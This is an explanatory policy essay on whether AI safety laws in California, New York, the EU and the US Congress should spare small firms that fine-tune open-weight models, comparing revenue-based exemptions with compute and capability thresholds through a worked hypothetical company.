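# Small firms, open-weight AI models and safety rules: exemption by company size or thresholds by model capability

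## How a small company comes to hold a powerful model

A small company no longer has to build a powerful AI model to have one. The developers of many strong models publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter. AI safety laws require companies that develop or supply advanced models to, for example, test them for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. Several of these laws exempt small companies from some or all such duties, on the reasoning that only a large company can build a dangerous model. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether the duties should depend on the size of the company, the computation used to train the model, or what the model can do.

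A hypothetical company has twelve employees and $3 million in yearly revenue. It downloads a model that another organisation trained with 2×10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations, a measure of how much computing went into the model). The company trains the model a little further on its own examples and sells access to the result. It has never built a model from scratch and could not afford to.

Real companies already do much the same. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3, one of the largest models anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and found seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Moonshot's licence also has a size exemption. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot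 only if its revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, so the hypothetical company, with $3 million, would not need one.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. A developer first sets these weights through pre-training, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the resulting base model with much less data and computation.

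Fine-tuning belongs to the later stage. It is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to change how the model behaves or what it can do, and anyone who holds the weights can do more of it. A model whose weights are public is an open-weight model. (The looser phrase "open source" usually promises too much, since most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

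One of the two main ways to fine-tune a model is full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. This took 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, or a little over two weeks if the job used the team's whole cluster of 192. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $290,000, about a tenth of the hypothetical company's yearly revenue, which is a serious but not impossible expense for a firm of twelve people.

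A company can modify a model more cheaply by training an adapter, a small add-on, and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the company freezes a table of weights with d rows and k columns and adds to it the product of two thin tables, one d by r and the other r by k, where r is a small number such as 8. Training then adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%.

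A company can fine-tune a small model on a desktop computer. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters on one compact workstation to extract merchant information from financial transactions, and its 23 training runs averaged about 20 hours each. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 2 to 6 hours per run on a single data-centre chip for models of up to about 3 billion parameters. These times don't carry over directly to a model as large as the one in the hypothetical case. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a server with several such chips, because even a frozen model has to sit in memory while the adapter trains. Dell lists a server built around Nvidia's B300 processors as the compatible machine for Kimi K3, and a small company can rent such a server.

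Safeguards are the training or filters that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. A developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon, and might also run a separate filter over what users type and what the model produces. Customers cannot switch off the filter when the model stays on the developer's own servers, but anyone who downloads public weights can choose not to run a filter and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues conclude that open-weight models' safeguards are easier to remove and their use is harder to monitor. They add that release is irreversible, because a hosting site can take a model down but cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

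The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. A downstream modifier is a person or firm that alters someone else's model, as the twelve-person company does when it fine-tunes. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, prefer the broader term "downstream developer", which also covers people who leave the weights untouched and build software around a model to make it more capable. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinational corporations, and there are many of them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which appeared to be altered versions of earlier ones.

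### Counting the computation

Much of the dispute turns on the quantity of computation used in training, and a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of it:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. The result is the total number of operations, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that the Institute for Law & AI hosts, likens it to the distance a car has travelled.

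The database *Compute-intensive models* estimates the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B by multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters by 15.6 trillion tokens. The result is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's published figure. The model in the hypothetical case could have 300 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, which gives about 2×10^25 FLOP by the same formula.

Fine-tuning barely registers on this scale. Teknium and colleagues had a dataset of about 19 billion tokens and trained on 56 billion, which implies roughly three passes through it. Six times 405 billion times 56 billion is 1.4×10^23 FLOP, less than 0.4% of what Meta had spent on the original. This was a heavy fine-tune, too. If the twelve-person company trained its 300-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens, it would add about 2×10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the original total. (An adapter brings the 6 down to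 about 4, because the frozen weights need no corrections. It saves far more memory than arithmetic.)

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N in the formula is the number of parameters active for a given token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the predecessor of Kimi K3, reports 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 3×10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 9.3×10^25, which would wrongly put the model above a legal threshold of 10^25, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act.

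There is also no agreed standard for which computation to count. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, but the AI Act counts all computation meant to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning.

### Why regulators spare small firms

Cost is part of the answer, because many compliance expenses are fixed. A company has to write a safety policy, commission tests and pay a lawyer whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose these duties cost $300,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for the twelve-person company and 0.003% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A uniform rule can therefore push small firms out of a market.

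The other part is proportionality, the principle that the weight of a legal duty should match its purpose. The principle binds lawmakers in the European Union, because Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limits the Union's action to what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. In the United States it works more as a standard of good rule-making. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, describes well-designed regulation as proportionate, meaning that obligations match the risk, organisations have the resources to comply, and the burden does not curb innovation. The report also cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States and 29 other governments agreed to consider a proportionate approach to AI.

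Size exemptions are a familiar way of putting this into practice. American workplace-safety rules, to take one of the California report's examples, partly excuse businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. (With twelve, the hypothetical company would just miss out.)

Proportionality requires duties that match the risk, so a small firm with a very dangerous product would get no relief on that ground alone. The case for exempting small firms also depends on the premise that small AI companies pose small risks, which regulators had decent reason to believe. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company with $3 million in revenue cannot spend. Size and danger seemed so closely linked that it hardly mattered which one a law measured. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024,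 included a training cost of $100 million in its test for covered models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists as an advantage of computation-based thresholds that they cover potentially dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers".

### Where open weights break the assumption

The reasoning behind exempting small companies is that dangerous abilities come from very large training runs, which only large companies can afford, so small companies do not have dangerous models.

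The argument's conclusion fails even if its earlier steps are true, because the last step assumes that a small company can hold only the models it can train. That was the case only while developers kept their weights private. Once a developer has paid for a training run and published the weights, another company need only pay for a download and some rented chips.

The claim that only large companies can train such models is also open to question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small entity with a hugely influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount.

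Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains why Moonshot gives away such an expensive model. The company can still sell access to its own hosted version, and wide adoption extends its influence even where it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. American export controls on chips have worsened that hardware shortage. American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the most capable models of any kind by only three months on average.

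Most of what people do with downloaded models is presumably useful, or at least harmless. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, which upstream developers seldom have the time or specialist knowledge to make themselves. But modifiers can also strip out safeguards or add abilities, which is difficult to regulate because responsibility for the outcome is then split. Williams and colleagues point out that an upstream developer cannot foresee every change that others will make, while a modifier may know too little about how the original was built to recognise the risks in its own version. The upstream developer may have met every legal duty through safeguards that the altered copy no longer has. If the modifier is also too small for the law to cover, there is a coverage gap in which someone supplies a dangerous model and no safety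 duty applies to them.

### What a rule can turn on

A firm-size exemption excuses small companies from a rule, with size usually measured by revenue or headcount. Size is easy to find in a company's accounts, and the company knows in advance whether it qualifies, but its size gives no information about the model.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal rules apply. It attaches to the model, and a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. But computation is a proxy for danger, and the threshold was designed with the original developer in mind.

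A capability threshold is a line at what a model is shown to be able to do, such as helping to build a biological weapon. This comes closest to the thing regulators worry about. The price, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, is that nobody has the result until the model exists, and experts have yet to settle which tests deserve trust. (The report also considers lines based on impact, for instance the number of commercial users.)

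The twelve-person company is tiny by size, but its classification by computation depends on whose work counts. If the original training run is included, its model took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold and below the 10^26 threshold in an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked. The company's own contribution might be 2×10^21 FLOP, far below both thresholds. What the altered model can do is unknown until somebody tests it.

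There are three main positions on what the law should do about such a company:

- Supporters of firm-size exemptions would free it from safety duties because its revenue is low, and would keep those duties for companies that can afford them.
- Supporters of thresholds that ignore size would hold it to the same duties as a large company whenever its model crosses a set line of computation or capability.
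- Those who look upstream would put the main duties on the organisations that release and host open-weight models, which are fewer and generally better resourced than the modifiers and can act before the copies spread.

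## What present and proposed laws require of a small modifier

Suppose the twelve-person company is based in California and sells access to its altered model there, in New York and in the European Union. No AI safety law in any of the three places clearly requires it to test that model for dangerous abilities. This is mostly because the laws place their main duties on whoever trained a very large model, and a firm that only fine-tunes one usually doesn't meet the definition, whatever its revenue. Revenue thresholds matter more to small companies that train very large models themselves.

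### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced current models. The law concerns catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The law sets two numerical thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold, because the total includes both the initial training and later modifications.

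The company's base model took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, a fifth of SB 53's 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning added about 2×10^21. To cross the threshold, the company would have to add 8×10^25 FLOP, about 40,000 times what its fine-tuning used. SB 53 therefore doesn't apply to the company, and this model doesn't bring the organisation that trained the original under the law either. The result would be the same if the company had $10 billion in revenue.

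Now suppose the company downloads a larger model, trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and gives it the same fine-tuning. The altered model is a frontier model because the cumulative count includes the original run. That does not necessarily make the company a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). But fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the counting rule expressly covers a developer's fine-tuning of an earlier model, so a regulator could argue that the company has trained a frontier model by doing the last part of its training.

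Short summaries of the statutory definition tend to omit its second half, which requires that the person have used, or intend to use, enough computing power in training the model to meet the 10^26 specification. The company used a fifty-thousandth of that. The regulator might reply that the specification includes the original run, so the company "used" the original developer's computation when it built on the result. This seems a strained reading of a clause about what a particular person has used. It would also make anyone who fine-tunes such a model a frontier developer, including a student with one rented chip. The better reading is that the fine-tuner is not a frontier developer, though no clause settles the point.

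Not much would change for the company if that reading turned out to be wrong. With $3 million in revenue it would be one of the smaller frontier developers, whose duties are light:

- It would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
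- It would have to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- It could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It could not retaliate against certain safety staff who report serious dangers.

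The heavier duties start at $500 million. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities and how it responds to any it finds. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers have none of these duties. The law's penalty section, which sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, also covers only large frontier developers. A small company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but it would face no fine under that section for failing to.

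While SB 53 was pending, amendments meant to address opposition raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The final law has no separate threshold for fine-tuned models, whereas the failed SB 1047 had one at 3×10^25 FLOP, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee. SB 53 also does not make the original developer liable for what others do with its model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law therefore does not hold the developer responsible for a copy whose safeguards a modifier has removed.

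In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes, but changing either threshold would require a new statute.

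A different California law, AB 2013, does apply to the twelve-person company. According to the official digest of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, existing law requires the developer of any generative AI system offered to Californians to publish documentation about its training data, and to do so again at each substantial modification. AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs, and it has no revenue or compute threshold. The company must therefore post a description of its fine-tuning data on its website. Because the duty concerns only data, a company could comply fully while selling a model with every safeguard removed. But the law does show that a legislature can write a rule for fine-tuners in a few words.

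### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives almost the same result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects.

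The compute threshold is again 10^26 FLOP, and Davis Polk confirms that later fine-tuning counts towards it. The company's ordinary model is therefore below the threshold in New York too. The law applies to frontier developers who "develop, deploy, or operate" frontier models in the state, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained" a frontier model. Hosting is clearly not training, so a firm that only hosts someone else's model is not covered, even though the law mentions deployment. Whether fine-tuning a model already over the threshold counts as training is as uncertain as in California, and the practical answer is probably the same.

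New York's original act used a test based on computation to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators replaced it with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum civil penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A heavily funded laboratory with few sales could have been a large developer under the old test but would not be one now. The amendment changed nothing for the twelve-person company, which was never near either threshold.

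Some duties apply to all frontier developers whatever their revenue, but Davis Polk notes that the most onerous ones, and the civil enforcement that goes with them, apply only to large developers. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, shorter than California's. The fine-tuner in the variant would have to meet that deadline if a court did treat it as a frontier developer, but it would again face little risk of a penalty for missing it.

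### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies at lower levels of computation, so it covers the base model in the hypothetical case. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider does not have to be based in the EU.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is indicative, so a narrow model above it may not count as general-purpose. The Act itself sets a second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption,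 and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These additional duties would matter most for a dangerous model. The base model in the hypothetical case, at 2×10^25 FLOP, is above the systemic-risk threshold, so its original developer has all of these duties.

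The Act's exemption for open-source models is of little help to that developer. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and information about its architecture and use, does not have to produce the technical documentation or give information to companies downstream. It must still produce the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The guidelines also define "free and open" strictly. A licence that requires some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement, as Moonshot's does, probably does not qualify, even for a smaller model.

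The guidelines treat a modifier, such as the twelve-person company, as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission added an indicator, the one-third rule, to make this test easier to apply. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

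A light fine-tune is nowhere near that. Suppose the base model is a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters, and the company trains it on 100 million tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 100 million = 3×10^19 FLOP

A third of 2×10^25 FLOP is about 6.7×10^24 FLOP. The company's work is about 220,000 times smaller.

The larger fine-tune in the earlier example, on one billion tokens, still falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 3,700. Even the Hermes 4 project's full fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B used about a ninetieth of the computation the rule would require for that model. That project's computation cost roughly $290,000 for 1.4×10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, the twelve-person company would have to spend about $14 million to reach the threshold, which is more than four years' revenue. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 22 trillion tokens of training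 data to reach it, more than Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2.

Some developers don't publish how much computation went into their models. If a modifier doesn't know the figure for the original and cannot estimate it, the fallback under the guidelines is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3×10^24) for an original with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The light fine-tune uses about 110,000 times less computation than the first figure and 1,100 times less than the second.

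The threshold is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, so it is higher for larger models. For a base model trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. A company could modify that model using as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and still be under the threshold.

But the test is whether the change is significant, and computation is only the indicator. A company that fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing requests for help with a chemical weapon may greatly increase the risk from the model while using very little computation. There is a fair argument from the wording of the test that this company has become a provider. However, the Commission chose a numerical indicator so that modifiers could tell whether they counted as providers, and it acknowledges in its guidelines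 that few modifications may currently meet it. A small firm that relied on the number would have at least a good case for lenient treatment. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the Act means.

If the company did become a provider, the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) would limit its duties to the modification. For example, it could supplement the original developer's documentation with a description of its changes. It could not use the open-source exemption, because it sells access and does not release its altered weights. The model's systemic risk would also rule out the exemption.

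A small firm can also become a provider regardless of how much computation it uses. Some developers exclude the EU in their licence terms. If the exclusion is clear, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into its own product and sells that product in the EU as the model's provider. The twelve-person company could then owe the full set of duties for a model it had barely changed, so it should probably check the licence before working out its duties under the Act.

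### Relief for smaller firms in Europe

The AI Act does not exempt small firms from its duties on general-purpose models, but it does lighten some of their other burdens. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, extends several of these reliefs to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. The main reliefs are simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems (AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring) and a lower cap on fines. The cap is normally the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for the smaller firms it is the lower of the two.

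The twelve-person company already qualified as a small firm, so the extension gives it nothing new. More importantly, these reliefs don't affect who counts as the provider of a model. The lower cap for small firms is in Article 99 of the Act, but fines on providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101. The 2024 text of that article allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the twelve-person company, 3% is $90,000, so its cap would be €15 million, about five times its yearly revenue. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate and would be very unlikely to go near that figure. Still, where these duties apply in Europe, the Act makes little formal allowance for size, whereas California exempts smaller frontier developers from civil penalties altogether.

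The company does have some duties in Europe based on what it sells rather than how the model was trained. It must make clear to chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI system. If it sells the model for hiring or credit scoring, it will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. The Act's prohibitions, including the ban on nudification apps that began to apply in December 2026, also cover firms of every size. None of these rules would require the company to check whether a general-purpose chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

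### Federal review in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and so far the federal rules have come from the White House. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill released a few days later. The framework for the reviews followed in August and reportedly exempted American open-weight models.

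Such an exemption depends on the model's nationality and form of release, not on the company's size. If the twelve-person company started from one of Meta's open-weight models, the original would be exempt from review, but one of Moonshot's would not be. It is unclear whether an American firm's altered copy of a Chinese model would count as American.

The exemption may no longer stand. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These measures are much stricter than a voluntary review. An approval requirement that exempted every American open-weight model would leave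 a large gap, which is a reason to doubt that the exemption survived. But the administration encouraged American developers to release open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it may have wanted to keep the exemption. Either way, the measures concern frontier developers, and a firm that has only fine-tuned someone else's model is probably not one.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the results in California and New York would stay the same whichever bill passed.

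The FRONTIER Act developed from the draft that Roll Call reported in June, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. That draft also exempted companies by size. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all, while the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. A smaller company would have had no obligations under the draft, however powerful the model it trained.

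The next version dropped that condition. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* covers its introduction in July as H.R. 9925. In the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer is an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model with enough computing power to meet the specification, which is again 10^26 FLOP. Money matters only for the two higher tiers:

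- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

Both conditions must hold, and affiliates count. Each higher tier includes the duties of the lower ones, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). In the lowest tier, any developer above 10^26 FLOP must provide transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with that framework. A very large developer must also be assessed by a licensed outside body. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors,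 said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at startups.

The twelve-person company is outside the bill with its ordinary base model, for the same reason as in California. It is probably also outside with a base model above 10^26 FLOP. The model's total includes the original run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", nearly the same wording as California's. But the definition of a frontier developer again ties the training to an amount of computing power, and the company itself uses very little.

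The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it lists releasing the weights as an example. A large developer that published its weights would therefore have to consider the risk of doing so. The bill also treats unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which developers must report. But if a developer has published its weights under a licence that permits changes, a modifier who removes the model's refusals is authorised, and presumably there is nothing to report until harm follows or control is lost.

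The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute or financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. An official would review them at least every two years. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account improvements in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. But better efficiency lets developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has proposed, would require an act of Congress.

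All of this describes the July text. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, and the revision may have changed the thresholds.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

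How the twelve-person company would fare depends on the bill's definitions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier labs" and to the companies that build the most powerful systems, but gives no figure for computation or revenue. A fine-tuner hardly fits that description. Safety standards that attach to models could still apply to whoever deploys the company's altered model, because an altered copy of a frontier model is arguably still a frontier model. Under the liability rule, if the altered model breaks into a stranger's computer, "developer" could mean the organisation that trained the model, the company that changed it, or both.

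Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service about the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. The bill would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. A licensing law has to specify whether approval of a model covers modified copies. If it covers every later version, a modifier can remove the tested safeguards under someone else's licence. If each version needs its own approval, thousands of harmless fine-tunes would have to wait for approval unless the regulator could sort them quickly.

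The table gives the results for the company with its ordinary base model and with one above 10^26 FLOP. It omits duties unrelated to model safety, such as California's rule on training data.

| Regime | Trigger | Result with a 2×10^25 FLOP base model | Result with a base model above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Training a model with over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No duties | Probably none; at most the light duties of a smaller frontier developer |
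| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same two lines | No duties | Probably none; at most the light duties of a smaller frontier developer |
| EU AI Act (in force) | For a modifier, a significant change to the model, indicated by using over a third of the original computation | None under the one-third rule; arguable if the change greatly raises the risk | Same, with a higher line |
| White House review measures | Frontier models; American open-weight models reportedly exempt in August 2026 | Probably none | Probably none; status of the exemption unclear |
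| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Training a model with over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending | No duties | Probably none; at most transparency and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models, which must meet federal standards before deployment | Depends on the definition of a frontier model | Depends on whether an altered copy needs its own tests |
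| MONITOR Act (introduced) | Release of an advanced model, which needs prior approval | Depends on the definition of an advanced model | Depends on whether an altered copy needs its own approval |

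## The case for exempting small firms by revenue

Under most current laws and bills, the twelve-person company has no safety duties because it has done too little training of its own, and its revenue hardly matters. Some investors in AI start-ups think revenue should matter much more. They argue that it is a more practical test, since any company can report last year's revenue but there is no reliable way to divide a model's training among the companies involved. They also argue that a small company cannot afford to meet duties written for a large one.

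The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes this case most fully. Lawmakers kept asking the firm how to exempt "Little Tech", its name for start-ups, and Appenzeller and Perault (2025) answered with *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. Guido Appenzeller invests for the firm and Matt Perault runs its AI policy.

### Models that several companies train in turn

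Suppose one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and publishes the weights, and a start-up spends $10 million fine-tuning them. A law that applies above a certain training cost must specify whether the start-up's model counts as costing $10 million or $50 million. Counting only the $10 million leaves out most of the spending that produced the model. Counting the full $50 million can put the start-up over the threshold merely because it started from a good free model, and the start-up may have no way to find out what the original developer spent.

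Estimates of what a model cost to develop can vary enormously depending on which expenses are counted. Appenzeller and Perault discuss a model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek had its own large model write about a million worked solutions, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B on them. They estimate that the final training run probably cost under $1,000, while the research behind the solutions very likely cost millions. Including all related research and development at DeepSeek and Meta would bring the total closer to $1 billion.

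This is a good argument against thresholds based on training cost, such as the $100 million in SB 1047. It is weaker against compute thresholds, because the rules can state whose computation counts, as California's and the EU's do. Critics can object to where either rule sets the line, but a company can apply both.

Appenzeller also objects to computation thresholds because, he says, any number in a law is "a time bomb". In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between the two men, he says that AI chips have gone from about 4 trillion operations per second to about 4 quadrillion in ten years. If that continues, a hobbyist will eventually be able to train a model that now requires a data centre, and the law will cover the hobbyist. Inflation and market growth also push more firms over a revenue threshold, though far more slowly.

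Another advantage of revenue, in their view, is that it reflects use. A company earns it only after releasing a product and finding customers, and by then it can pay for lawyers and auditors. They also call it more "administrable", which seems right, since a company has to work out its revenue for tax anyway. But revenue can understate use, because a developer that gives its weights away may have many users and very little income.

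Appenzeller and Perault are vaguer about where to draw the line. They reject a Colorado proposal to set it at $5 million because that would cover many start-ups, though not the twelve-person company with $3 million in revenue. They mention a Texas proposal's $100 billion line and the $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on dominant online platforms as possible templates. California's line is $500 million. A revenue line at $550 billion would exempt every company whose main business is developing AI models, including the largest laboratories, so it would not separate small developers from large ones.

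### Sacks and the 10^25 line

The other half of the case is that competition suffers if fixed compliance costs push small companies out and leave the market to the biggest laboratories. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, has pressed this point for more than a year. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit an established company.

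Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sacks likened the idea of a federal AI agency to the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The columnist replied with computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Many small businesses in other trades survive despite fixed compliance costs.

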